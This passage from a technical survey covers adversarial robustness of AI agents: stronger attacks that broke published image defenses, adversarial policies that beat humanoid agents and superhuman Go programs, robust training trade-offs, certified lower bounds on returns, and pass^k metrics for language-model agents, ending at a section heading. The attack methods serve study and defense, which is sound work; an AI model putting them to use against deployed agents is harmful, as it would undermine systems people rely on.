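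Five published defenses for image classifiers were tested against stronger attacks. Two had seemed to keep accuracy at 75% under attack, but it fell below 10% for one and to zero for the other. Accuracy for two more fell from 36% and 15% to nearly zero. Only the fifth defense, which trained the classifier on attacked images, stayed close to its original 47%.

Many attacks use the gradient of the classifier's output to decide how to change each pixel. A defense can make this gradient useless without removing the errors it would have led to. Uesato and colleagues avoided the need for the gradient by adding random changes to an image in opposite directions and comparing the outputs. They suggest asking whether a test would have detected weaknesses if there were any. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that most papers proposing defenses are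 quickly shown to be incorrect, and they blame much of this on how difficult the evaluations are.

Training an agent against one attack can also make that attack a poor test. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Hopper, a one-legged robot trained against PA-AD, had a mean return of 2,521 under PA-AD but only 1,529 under the older attacker. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that the decisions of robustly trained Atari agents were still sensitive to small changes, but in different directions, which varied more over time. An attack that works well on ordinary agents may therefore miss the weaknesses of robust ones.

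The safest practice is to use several attacks, including at least one trained from scratch against the finished agent, and report the lowest score. An average across attacks is harder to interpret because adding weak attacks raises it. In a comparison of two robust training methods on a two-legged robot called Walker, one had the higher average score across five attacks (3,259 against 3,178), but the other scored higher under the strongest attack (1,224 against 1,042).

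### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

Training a new attacker for every agent is expensive, especially if the attacks are part of the agent's own training. In 2022, Liang, Sun and colleagues, in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, proposed a method called WocaR-RL that estimates the worst case directly. It first works out which actions an adversary could cause. If $A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)$ is the set of actions the agent might take at state $s$ under some permitted observation error, the worst-case value of taking action $a$ satisfies

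$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r + \gamma \min_{a' \in A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')} \underline{Q}(s',a')\Big]$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning has a similar equation with a maximum over all actions, because the agent is free to choose the best one. Here the minimum represents an adversary choosing among the actions it can make the agent take next.

The exact set of actions that permitted errors could cause is hard to compute, so Liang and colleagues calculate limits on how far the network's output can move and consider every action within those limits. This may include actions that no permitted error could cause, so the calculated worst-case value can be too low but not too high. In practice, a second neural network learns the values from the agent's past experience and adds errors of its own, so the estimate isn't a proven bound. It was still useful for training, during which it followed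 the trend of actual returns under attack, but on a different scale.

The agent then trains to do well on both ordinary and worst-case value. This favors routes that leave room for error. If two paths lead home and one passes close to a bomb, they are equally good without an adversary, but a small mistake matters much more on the path near the bomb.

On Walker, WocaR-RL achieved 20% more reward under the strongest attack than the best earlier method, which trained the agent and the PA-AD attacker in alternation. It also used about half the training samples and half the running time. The robot trained against PA-AD hopped on one leg, which the researchers saw as a possible sign of overfitting to its attacker, while the WocaR-RL robot lowered its body.

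The improvement was large but far from complete in some Atari games. In RoadRunner, WocaR-RL scored about 44,000 without an attack and 8,200 under the most damaging attack tried, while an ordinary agent fell from about 45,500 to zero.

### Opponents that win by playing badly

Most attackers can't edit an agent's observations. Another driver can't add noise to a car's camera image, but can drive strangely in front of it. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) asked whether an opponent's behavior alone could defeat an agent.

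One study used games between simulated humanoid robots whose policies had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps against earlier versions of their opponents. In one game, a runner tries to reach a line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of the time. The researchers then froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the runner's own training. The new blocker won 86% of the time. It never stood up, but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over.

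To test whether seeing the blocker caused the runner's losses to the adversary, the researchers fixed the runner's reading of its opponent's position at a typical starting value. This partly blinded runner won 99% of its games against the adversary. Against a normal blocker, it lost 78% of its games, up from 47% before the change. So information that helped the runner in ordinary games also gave the adversary a way to defeat it.

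Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games against the same runner, so unfamiliar behavior alone wasn't enough to beat it. Testing the runner against a few odd opponents would therefore have missed the problem, much as testing Ant with random sensor errors did.

The attack worked better against some victims than others. In a sumo game, where falling over means losing, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. In 88% of games, one victim fell over while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did. Four-legged robots, which have fewer joints to observe, were also less vulnerable than humanoids.

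Further training against the adversary protected the victim from that adversary. But when Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained victim, they found a new adversary that beat it by physically getting in its way. They found this somewhat encouraging, because repeated rounds might eventually leave only opponents that win by more ordinary means.

Go was a harder test because the best programs play far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries against KataGo, one of the strongest programs. The adversaries won more than 97% of their games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. They won by leading it into serious blunders, even though they weren't good at Go themselves.

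The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, so keeping a program private may not protect it if an attacker can practice on a similar one. Human experts could learn the strategy and use it to win consistently without a computer's help. This makes the weakness much more practical to exploit than one that depends on invisible changes to pixels.

KataGo's developers trained the program on the attack, but Wang and colleagues found that the core weakness remained. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) later tested three defenses, including a different kind of neural network and repeated rounds of attack and retraining. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries.

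KataGo was strong against ordinary opponents, and its results against them remain the right measure for someone who wants a strong practice partner. But those results did not reliably predict how it would do against the opponent best able to beat it. An evaluator can look for that opponent by training an adversary against the frozen program.

### What robust training costs

Robust training can make an agent perform worse when nobody is attacking it. The table compares ordinary training with two robust methods, using results from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* The smoothing method penalizes the agent's network for changing its action when the observation changes slightly. The alternating method trains the agent and a PA-AD attacker in turn. Each cell gives the mean return without an attack, followed by the lowest mean return under any attack tried.

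| Robot | Ordinary training | Smoothing | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 160 | 3,705 / 856 | 3,449 / 1,529 |
| Walker | 4,472 / 804 | 4,487 / 1,042 | 4,178 / 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 2,512 | 6,289 / 3,840 |
| Ant | 5,687 / −2,580 | 4,292 / −1,296 | 5,469 / 2,986 |

Training for robustness can reduce ordinary return severely or not at all. Smoothing halved HalfCheetah's ordinary return, while the alternating method reduced it by 12%. Both methods improved Hopper's ordinary return, perhaps because the steadier policy fell over less often or because of luck in training. These results show no fixed trade-off between ordinary performance and robustness, and a large loss may just mean that the training method is poor.

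Whether a loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks happen. If a robust agent gives up some return in ordinary episodes and gains some in attacked ones, it has the better mean when the share of attacked episodes is above

$$\frac{\text{ordinary loss}}{\text{ordinary loss} + \text{gain under attack}}$$

On HalfCheetah, the alternating method lowers the return by 828 without an attack and raises it by 4,500 under attack, so it is worth using if more than about 16% of episodes involve an attack. That threshold is 52% for smoothing on HalfCheetah and about 4% for the alternating method on Ant. If the returns reflect how bad a failure is, someone who expects one attack in a thousand episodes would do better with ordinary training on both robots. If a successful attack would destroy the robot, the threshold could be far lower.

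The calculation assumes that the worst attack found is the one that will occur. A weaker attacker would do less damage to the ordinary agent, which would make robust training less worthwhile, while a stronger attacker could do more damage to either agent.

Losses are smaller in Atari games. Liang and colleagues report that WocaR-RL reduced the ordinary score by about 7% in BankHeist, 8% in Freeway and 3% in RoadRunner, and left it unchanged in Pong. Robust training also takes more computation, since methods that train an attacker alongside the agent need roughly twice as many samples.

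Protection against one kind of disturbance may not extend to others. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark by Gu, Shi and colleagues, lets researchers disturb an agent's observations, actions, rewards and environment in more than 60 tasks. Tests on the benchmark revealed significant weaknesses in both standard algorithms and those designed to be robust.

### Standards between the mean and the minimum

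An evaluator who finds the mean too lenient and the minimum too strict can choose something in between. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the Worst and Average Case*, proposed a family of scores with one adjustable number. Let $\ell(\delta)$ be the loss when the input has an error $\delta$, and suppose that errors follow some known distribution. The score is

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\ell(\delta)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}$$

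At $q = 1$ this is the average loss, and as $q$ grows it approaches the largest loss. If 99% of errors lose an agent 10 points and the other 1% lose it 100, the score is 10.9 at $q = 1$, 14.1 at $q = 2$, 63 at $q = 10$, and almost 100 when $q$ is very large. The loss can't be negative, so for an agent it could be the shortfall from a target return. But a value such as $q = 10$ has no obvious practical meaning, so choosing it over 5 or 20 may be hard to justify.

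In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) require good performance under all but a small fraction ρ of errors, a standard that is easier to explain. The score is the smallest value that the loss exceeds for at most a fraction ρ of errors. In the same example, it is 10 for ρ = 1% and 100 for ρ = 0.5%. Like any quantile, it doesn't depend on how large the loss is for the rarest errors.

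Both standards were designed for models that give one answer to each input. An agent may make thousands of decisions in an episode, so a harmful error that is rare at each step can be likely over the whole episode. An evaluator should therefore apply the fraction to whole episodes rather than single steps.

A more basic limitation is that both assume a distribution of errors. That assumption is reasonable for a noisy sensor, whose errors an engineer can measure, but not for a person searching for the one error in a thousand that makes the agent fail.

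In *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) prepare a set of policies rather than committing to a single compromise. After deployment, they choose between the policies according to the returns each produces. The set should contain only non-dominated policies, meaning that no alternative does at least as well against every attack and better against some.

In the HalfCheetah results, for example, if the only two conditions are no attack and the worst attack found, the alternating method's policy is better than the smoothing method's in both, so there is no reason to keep the smoothing method's policy. The ordinary policy is better than the alternating one without an attack but worse with one, so neither dominates the other. An operator could start with the ordinary policy and switch to the alternating one if returns began to fall.

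This can recover much of the performance that a permanently cautious agent gives up, but the operator loses some return before discovering the attack. That loss may be acceptable for a robot that can try again after a bad episode. It is much less acceptable for a helicopter, where the first successful attack may cause a crash, or against an attacker who waits until the ordinary policy is back in control.

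## Proven lower bounds on an agent's return

Unlike a test against attackers, a certificate proves that an agent's return, or more often its mean return, stays above some number $\underline{G}$ for every disturbance up to a stated size. For a sequence of observation errors $\delta$ with total size at most $B$, it has the form

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le B} \mathbb{E}[G \mid \delta] \;\ge\; \underline{G}$$

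Most certificates measure the size of an attack by its $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, an attack of size 1 can turn a single black pixel white, or change every pixel in one 84 by 84 image by about 0.012, which is about three brightness levels out of 256.

### One action or a whole episode

The easiest approach is to certify one action at a time, by proving that no error up to some radius would change the agent's choice. If the proof holds at every step, an attack within that radius cannot change the return.

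A single uncertified step can void the guarantee for the whole episode, because a different action leads to a different state, and the agent may then pass through states that nobody has checked. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being certifiable, only 37% of 100-step episodes are certifiable throughout, and less than 1% of 500-step episodes. Kumar, Levine and Feizi point out in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that bounding the total reward directly avoids this problem, because some actions can change without affecting the total much.

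In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, some actions matter much more than others. In *CROP*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) calculated a radius for each step, the largest error the agent's choice could withstand. The radius was small just after the ball set off toward the opponent, when the agent had nothing urgent to do, and large when the ball was coming back. An attacker could therefore change many of the agent's actions without winning a point.

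### The lowest value an action could have

Agents such as DQN use a neural network to predict each action's value, which is the agent's mean return after taking that action. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) describes CARRL, a method that calculates how low each prediction could go if the observation is slightly wrong.

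CARRL starts with an interval for each measurement, such as a position known to within 10 centimeters, and passes the intervals through the network layer by layer. The networks consist largely of ReLUs, units that leave a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If a unit's input interval is entirely positive or entirely negative, its graph over that interval is a straight line and the calculation loses no precision. If the interval runs from −1 to 3, the graph bends at zero, and CARRL encloses it between two straight lines. The lower line goes down to −0.75, although the unit never outputs less than zero. This gap makes the final bound lower than it needs to be.

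The result is a linear function of the observation, so its lowest value has a simple formula. If $s_i$ is each observed measurement and $\epsilon_i$ is the largest possible error in it, the bound for an action is

$$\underline{Q} = c + \sum_i A_i s_i - \sum_i \epsilon_i |A_i|$$

where $c$ and the $A_i$ come from the network's weights and the bounding lines.

CARRL takes the action whose value has the highest lower bound. Suppose the network predicts a value of 10 for driving straight on and 8 for swerving, but the possible values range from 2 to 12 for driving straight on and from 6 to 9 for swerving. An ordinary DQN agent drives straight on, while CARRL swerves because 6 is higher than 2. The ranges also limit what CARRL loses by not knowing the true state. No action can be worth more than 12 and swerving is worth at least 6, so the loss is at most 6.

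*CartPole* is a task in which an agent balances a pole for up to 200 steps. In an earlier paper on CARRL, *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), random sensor noise reduced an ordinary agent's return from 199 to 141, and CARRL raised it to 180. These are test results, and CARRL doesn't prove that the return will stay above any particular number. Its bound applies to the network's prediction of the return, and Everett and colleagues assume that training has made those predictions correct. Even a correct prediction holds only if the agent sees accurately from the next step on, but the attacker may interfere again.

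Sensor errors can also exceed any fixed interval. For normally distributed errors, Everett and colleagues suggest an interval of two standard deviations, which covers about 95% of readings. If the errors are independent, the chance that all the readings in a 100-step episode stay within the interval is less than 1%.

### Turning noise into a guarantee

Randomized smoothing, which researchers first developed for image classifiers, doesn't require analyzing the network's internals. The agent adds fresh, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation before acting on it. If an attacker shifts an observation by much less than $\sigma$, the result usually looks like something the noise alone could have produced, so the attack can't greatly change the probability of any outcome. An evaluator can therefore estimate the agent's return from many noisy episodes without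 an attacker, then subtract the most an attack could reduce it to get a lower bound.

CROP includes two bounds of this kind. Let $F(\delta)$ be the return when the observation errors over an episode of $H$ steps are $\delta$, and suppose that returns always lie between $J_{\min}$ and $J_{\max}$. Averaging over the noise $\Delta$ gives a smooth function, $\tilde F(\delta) = \mathbb{E}[F(\delta + \Delta)]$. Its slope in any direction $u$ of length 1 satisfies

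$$u \cdot \nabla \tilde F = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(\delta+\Delta)\,(u\cdot\Delta)\big] \;\le\; \frac{J_{\max}-J_{\min}}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|u\cdot\Delta| = \frac{J_{\max}-J_{\min}}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}$$

The last step uses the fact that $u \cdot \Delta$ is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the attacker can change each observation by at most $\epsilon$, the changes over the whole episode have a total size of at most $\epsilon\sqrt{H}$. Multiplying this distance by the steepest possible slope gives the expectation bound:

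$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid \text{attack}] \;\ge\; \tilde F(0) - (J_{\max}-J_{\min})\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{H}}{\sigma}$$

The percentile bound uses the distribution of returns instead of only their mean and range. Let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. If a share $P$ of episodes return $y$ or less without an attack, the share under attack is at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(P) + \epsilon\sqrt{H}/\sigma)$. To find a value that the $p$-quantile can't fall below under attack, the evaluator therefore looks up a lower quantile $p'$ of the unattacked returns:

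$$p' = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\epsilon\sqrt{H}}{\sigma}\right)$$

Both bounds depend on the ratio $\epsilon\sqrt{H}/\sigma$. The ratio doubles if the attacker's errors double in size or the episode becomes four times as long. More noise lowers the ratio but also makes the agent's observations less reliable.

As an example, suppose that returns range from 0 to 100 with a mean of 80 under noise, and that $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. For comparison, the table uses the same mean at every episode length.

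| Steps | Ratio | Bound on the mean | Unattacked quantile that bounds the median | Unattacked quantile that bounds the 5% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 | 40 | 31% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.2 | 16% | 0.4% |
| 400 | 2 | below 0 | 2.3% | 0.013% |

At 100 steps, the expectation bound guarantees almost nothing. But if the 16% quantile of returns without an attack is 65, the percentile bound guarantees a median return of at least 65 under attack. Wu and colleagues describe their expectation bound as too loose for practical use. Its slope limit is twice as large as necessary, because one can measure returns from the middle of their range without changing the slope. Correcting this would raise the bound at 100 steps to about 40, but it would still not account for how the returns are distributed.

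The percentile bound eventually requires more episodes than are available. At 400 steps, a guarantee for the 5% quantile requires the 0.013% quantile of unattacked returns, which is about the worst episode in 7,700. By the rule of three, the lowest of 10,000 returns is a 95% confidence bound only on the 0.03% quantile, so 10,000 episodes are too few for a guarantee. In the Atari tests, which used 10,000 episodes of 500 steps, a guarantee for the median can cover errors of at most about $0.15\sigma$ per step.

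### When the attacker adapts

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs of these two bounds fix the noise for the whole episode in advance, so the proofs don't cover an attacker who reacts to events. For example, if random noise has just made a car drift toward the curb, an attacker might save most of the permitted error for the next few steps. The size of a later shift then depends on earlier noise, so the noisy observations no longer follow a simple shifted normal distribution.

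Kumar and colleagues proved a bound that allows for this. Their attacker sees everything that has happened so far, including past noise, and can divide a total budget $B$ among the steps in any way. If some event has probability $p$ without an attack, then

$$P(\text{event} \mid \text{attack}) \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

The proof first shows that choosing errors at random doesn't help the attacker, since some fixed rule works at least as well. At the last step where the attacker uses any of the budget, earlier events are settled and normally distributed noise is the same in every direction, so only the size of the shift affects the worst possible outcome. The attacker could therefore have used the rest of the budget one step earlier without changing the bound. Repeating this argument moves the whole budget to the first observation, where the calculation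 is simple.

This means that no strategy in any game can do more damage than an attack on the first observation could do in the worst possible game. In a real game, attacking the first observation may not be the best strategy. With $B = \epsilon\sqrt{H}$, the theorem also gives CROP's percentile formula, so the formula holds against adaptive attackers, although CROP's own proof doesn't establish this.

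Agent A returned 100 in 99% of episodes and −500 in the rest. Suppose these figures already include the smoothing noise. An adversary with a budget of $0.5\sigma$ can then lower the agent's success rate to $\Phi(2.33 - 0.5)$, or 96.6%, but no further, so its mean return is at least about 80. When many returns are possible, Kumar and colleagues apply the formula to the probability of exceeding each one and add up the results.

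The method, called policy smoothing, was tested on four tasks, with 10,000 episodes used for each 95% confidence bound. On CartPole and a version of Pong that ends after one point, the smoothed agent's certified mean return was higher than an ordinary agent's mean return under an actual attack.

The method failed on a full game of Pong, which lasts until one side has 21 points. The bound must hold even in games where one early error ruins everything that follows, but a lost point in Pong has little effect on the next one. Suppose an agent wins 95% of points and the attacker has a budget of $0.5\sigma$ for each point. The one-point certificate guarantees a win rate of 87%. Over 20 points, the same rate of attack gives a total budget of about $2.2\sigma$, and the guarantee falls to 28%.

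Kumar and colleagues constructed a one-step game in which an attack reduces the success rate to exactly the level in their formula, so no proof can tighten the bound without further assumptions. A tighter bound for Pong would have to use the fact that points are nearly independent.

### Following every possible episode

CROP also includes a tree search that produces a lower bound on the return that is absolute apart from sampling error. The search applies to an agent that averages its predicted action values over many noisy copies of each observation and takes the action with the highest average.

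Let $v_1$ be the highest averaged value in some state and $v_k$ the value of another action, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. An attacker can't make the agent take that other action unless the error is at least

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(v_1) - \Phi^{-1}(v_k)\Big)$$

If the two values are 0.7 and 0.6 and $\sigma$ is 0.1, this radius is about 0.014. The search can then ignore the alternative if the error limit is 0.01, but has to consider both actions if the limit is 0.02.

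The search simulates every action that the permitted errors could cause, then does the same in each resulting state until the episode ends. The lowest return on any branch is the certified bound. The search then raises the error limit to the next value at which a new action becomes possible and explores the new branches.

The number of branches can grow exponentially. If an attacker could change the agent's choice between two actions at 20 different steps, there might be about a million episodes to simulate. The search can abandon a branch once its return reaches the lowest total found so far, but only if rewards are never negative. Runs took from a few hours to five days. Wu and colleagues limited episodes to 200 steps on Atari and only 10 on CartPole. They also needed a deterministic simulator that could go back to earlier states. Each result applied to a single starting state.

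Sampling error can build up too. Each estimate of an action's radius comes from 10,000 noisy copies of an observation and holds with 95% confidence. Wu and colleagues put the confidence in the whole search at $0.95^N$, where $N$ is the number of attackable states it explores. They expect $N$ to be small, but 14 such states would bring the confidence below 50%. Requiring higher confidence at each step would solve this. Kumar and colleagues, for example, used 99.975% confidence at each of CartPole's 200 steps to reach 95% overall.

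### Where the attack meets the proof

Wu and colleagues certified agents on Pong and on Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road. Some agents were trained in the ordinary way, and others with several methods meant to make them robust. On Freeway, the most robust agents kept their ordinary performance even with noise as large as $\sigma = 4$. On Pong, a suitable $\sigma$ for almost all agents was only between 0.01 and 0.03.

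The best agent on Freeway came from RadialRL, which trains an agent to minimize a worst-case estimate of its loss. With errors of up to 1.2 in each observation and a $\sigma$ of 0.75, the tree search gave a lower bound of 2 points on the agent's return over 200 steps. Raising $\sigma$ to 1 reduced the bound to 1 point, so more noise doesn't always improve it. On Pong, the bound was above zero only for small errors and little noise.

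The researchers also attacked the agents, which gave an upper bound on the worst-case return. For a wide range of error limits, the return under attack exactly equaled the lower bound from the tree search. The attack was fairly simple and used gradients to choose an error at each step, but where the two figures are equal, the lower bound proves that no stronger attack could reduce the return further.

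Some agents had the same return under attack but very different proven lower bounds. An evaluator who relied on testing alone would have rated them equal, although only some had a bound close to the measured return. For the others, the evaluator can't tell whether the attack was too weak or the bound was too low.

The gap was wider for policy smoothing, whose agents withstood Kumar and colleagues' attack much better than their certificates guaranteed. The researchers couldn't tell whether the certificates were too loose or the attack was too weak. Smoothed agents are hard to attack because each decision depends on noise that the attacker can't predict. The attacker planned by averaging over 128 noise samples, but the agent acted on only one.

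### Certificates by convex optimization

Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, approached the problem through probability distributions. An attack makes some episodes more likely and others less so. ReCePS considers every distribution $q$ within some distance $\epsilon'$ of the unattacked distribution $p$ and finds the lowest mean return among them:

$$\min_{q:\, D(q \,\|\, p) \le \epsilon'} \mathbb{E}_{q}[G]$$

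The distance limit is wide enough to include every permitted attack, so the result is a valid lower bound on the agent's return. Finding this bound is a convex optimization problem, which computers can solve reliably, and a mathematical transformation reduces the problem to choosing two numbers. ReCePS uses 1,000 noisy episodes to choose them and another 10,000 to calculate a bound with 99% confidence.

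Mu and colleagues obtained higher guarantees than policy smoothing on CartPole and Freeway, especially for larger attacks on Freeway. The advantage shrank as they added more noise. The improvement probably comes from using the sampled returns more efficiently. If the exact distribution of returns were known, policy smoothing's bound on the mean would already be the best possible, because the one-step game that attains the bound can be extended to any set of returns.

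Unlike policy smoothing, ReCePS also covers attackers who replace some of the agent's actions. As a defense, the agent chooses its worst-rated action with a fixed probability during both training and use.

In September 2026, Li and colleagues extended the ReCePS method to exponential utility, a score that falls below the mean return when returns vary. With $\beta = -0.01$, agent A's exponential utility is about −61 even without an attack, compared with a mean return of 94. A certificate for this score gives much more weight to rare disasters than a certificate for the mean does.

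Agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds, even when the bound was on the ordinary mean return. In the Lunar Lander task, the bounds rose as the training value of $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. A simpler task, in which an agent decides when to repair a machine, suggests why. A cautious agent repairs the machine at an earlier stage of wear, so a slightly wrong reading is less likely to make it wait too long, but an extremely cautious agent wastes money on unnecessary repairs.

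The derivation assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation. Li and colleagues argue that an early error affects everything that follows, but this doesn't prove that later errors are harmless. The policy smoothing theorem limits how much an adaptive attack can change the probability of any event in the episode, so the bound may hold even without the assumption.

Both ReCePS and the 2026 method offer a separate certificate for attackers with a limit on the sum of the absolute changes, but it can be very loose. If that sum is at most half of $\sigma$, the certificate allows for an attack that moves up to $2\Phi(0.25) - 1$, or about 20%, of the probability from good episodes to bad ones, so Agent A's guaranteed mean would be −24. Policy smoothing guarantees a mean of 80 against the same attacks, because the square root of the sum of the squared changes is never larger than the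 sum of the absolute changes.

### A worst-case mean is still a mean

Papers on certification often call their results worst-case guarantees, but these guarantees usually take the worst case only over attacks. They still average over randomness in the environment, the agent and the smoothing noise.

| Certificate | Quantity with a guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|
| CARRL | A network's prediction of the mean return after one action |
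| CROP, expectation bound | Mean return |
| CROP, percentile bound | A chosen quantile of the returns |
| CROP, tree search | The return from one starting state in a deterministic simulator |
| Policy smoothing | The probability of an event, or the mean return |
| ReCePS | Mean return |
| Li and colleagues | Exponential utility of the return |

Agent A's certified mean of 80 is compatible with a return of −500 in 3.4% of episodes, more than three times its failure rate without an attack. An operator who cares about crashes would learn more from a certificate for the failure probability, which policy smoothing can provide from the same test episodes. Averaging the percentile bounds below the chosen level would also give a bound on CVaR, but the lowest of these percentile bounds would need a very large number of test episodes.

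### Proofs that cover every state

Formal verification aims to prove, without sampling, that a controller behaves correctly from every state in a region. It could show that a car never leaves its lane, whatever its starting position. Unlike the bounds from smoothing, such a proof has no confidence level attached, but it requires a mathematical model of both the network and the environment.

Network size is the main obstacle. Everett and colleagues note that calculating the exact output range of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known method is efficient in every case. A ReLU whose input could be positive or negative creates two cases to check. Twenty such units can create about a million combinations, and 100 about $10^{30}$. Good software can rule out many combinations at once, but not always enough to make the calculation practical.

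Approximate bounds like those in CARRL are much faster. The method that CARRL builds on can take less than 0.2 seconds to check a network that recognizes handwritten digits, but that check covers only small changes to one image. Covering every state of a system with four measurements, each divided into 100 intervals, would require checking 100 million boxes. For a controller that works from camera images, the number would be vastly larger.

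The proof also has to track the controller over time. Approximation at one step enlarges the calculated set of states the system might be in at the next, and this set can grow until it includes failures that could never happen. Proofs over a whole region are therefore most practical for small networks with few inputs and a simple, known environment.

Such a proof applies only under its assumptions. For example, the proof for the Mountain Car controller described earlier assumed that the car started at rest, so it didn't rule out the rare failures that appeared when the starting speed varied.

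### When a certificate applies

A certificate for observation errors doesn't cover changes to the environment, such as a slippery road. It also doesn't cover poisoned training data, where an attacker alters the records the agent learns from. An agent with a hidden trigger could still have a high certified return if the trigger requires a larger change to its observations than the certificate covers. A certificate against poisoning would have to bound how much the altered records could change the policy.

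Even for observation errors, the permitted changes are often small. In a 100-step game of one-point Pong, a total budget of 1 spread evenly across all pixels changes each pixel by less than a third of a brightness level. The same budget could allow a more noticeable change in one frame, but a sticker on the screen or a blocked camera would usually exceed it.

The guarantee also covers only the smoothed agent. If the operator removes the noise because the agent performs better without it, the guarantee no longer applies. Policy smoothing needs only one noisy copy of each observation, so it adds little computation. The agent in CROP's tree search evaluates its network on 10,000 noisy copies before each action, which took between 2 and 9 seconds in the tests, too slow for driving a car or playing Pong in real time.

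The smoothing methods compute their bounds from the returns of unattacked episodes, which usually come from a simulator. The proof accounts for the limited number of episodes but not for differences between the simulator and the real world. If agent A fails in 2% of unattacked episodes in the real world instead of 1%, its guaranteed mean against a budget of half of $\sigma$ drops from 80 to 64.

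## Repeated trials of language-model agents

Most of the proofs described so far need a small network or thousands of simulated episodes that take little compute. An agent built on a large language model seldom meets either condition, so evaluators give it tasks and count how often it succeeds. They usually run each task once and report one success rate for the whole benchmark.

El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, trace the practice of reporting a single accuracy score to a period when people mostly tested models that turned one input into one output. Overall accuracy on a fixed set of questions described those models fairly well. A single number also makes models easy to rank and, as Rabanser and colleagues note, gives developers a clear target. But an agent takes many steps, and it can complete a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Some of this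 variation remains even when the model always picks its most likely next word, because rounding errors depend on how a busy server groups its calculations.

Suppose agents F and G both succeed in 60% of runs. F always completes the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, while G has a 60% chance of completing each task. Evaluators can't distinguish the two by running each task once, but they can by running each task five times. The difference matters because F's user can learn which tasks not to give it, while G's user has to check every result.

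### Succeeding once or every time

Two statistics summarize repeated attempts at a task. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle requests from simulated customers. The metric is the probability that an agent succeeds in all k trials of a task, whereas pass@k is the probability that it succeeds in at least one. For an agent with a 70% success rate and independent trials, pass@3 is 97% and pass^3 is 34%. pass@k is suitable when a programmer can generate several solutions and keep one that works, and pass^k when an agent issues refunds without human review.

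Evaluators don't know $p$, so they estimate both statistics from $n$ runs, of which $c$ succeeded:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The symbol $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs out of $n$. The estimate of pass^k is therefore the share of possible groups of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, credit the pass@k formula to Chen and colleagues and the pass^k formula to τ-bench. Both formulas give unbiased estimates, meaning their average over many repetitions of the test equals the true value.

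A single estimate can still be far off. Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, give the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. Only one of the 45 possible groups of eight contains no failure, so the estimated pass^8 is 2.2%. They read this as a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, the chance of eight successes in a row is $0.8^8$, or 17%. For that agent, a ten-run test can turn out as follows:

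| Successes in 10 runs | Chance of this result | Estimated pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 32% | 0% |
| 8 | 30% | 2.2% |
| 9 | 27% | 20% |
| 10 | 11% | 100% |

The estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average 17%, as they should. Most of that average comes from the one test in nine with no failures.

El Filali and Bedar use a simpler formula, $(c/n)^k$. For 8 successes in 10 runs and $k = 8$, it gives 17%, which is correct here because the observed success rate equals the true one. Over many ten-run tests of the same agent, however, its estimates would average 29%, because raising a rate to the eighth power magnifies overestimates more than underestimates.

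The practical remedy is to use many more runs than $k$. Even 16 runs may be too few for pass^8. When Agarwal, Das and colleagues had a customer-support agent check refund eligibility 16 times with each simulated user personality, it succeeded 14 or 15 times. That one extra failure lowered the estimated pass^8 from 50% to 23%.

### Why the average success rate isn't enough

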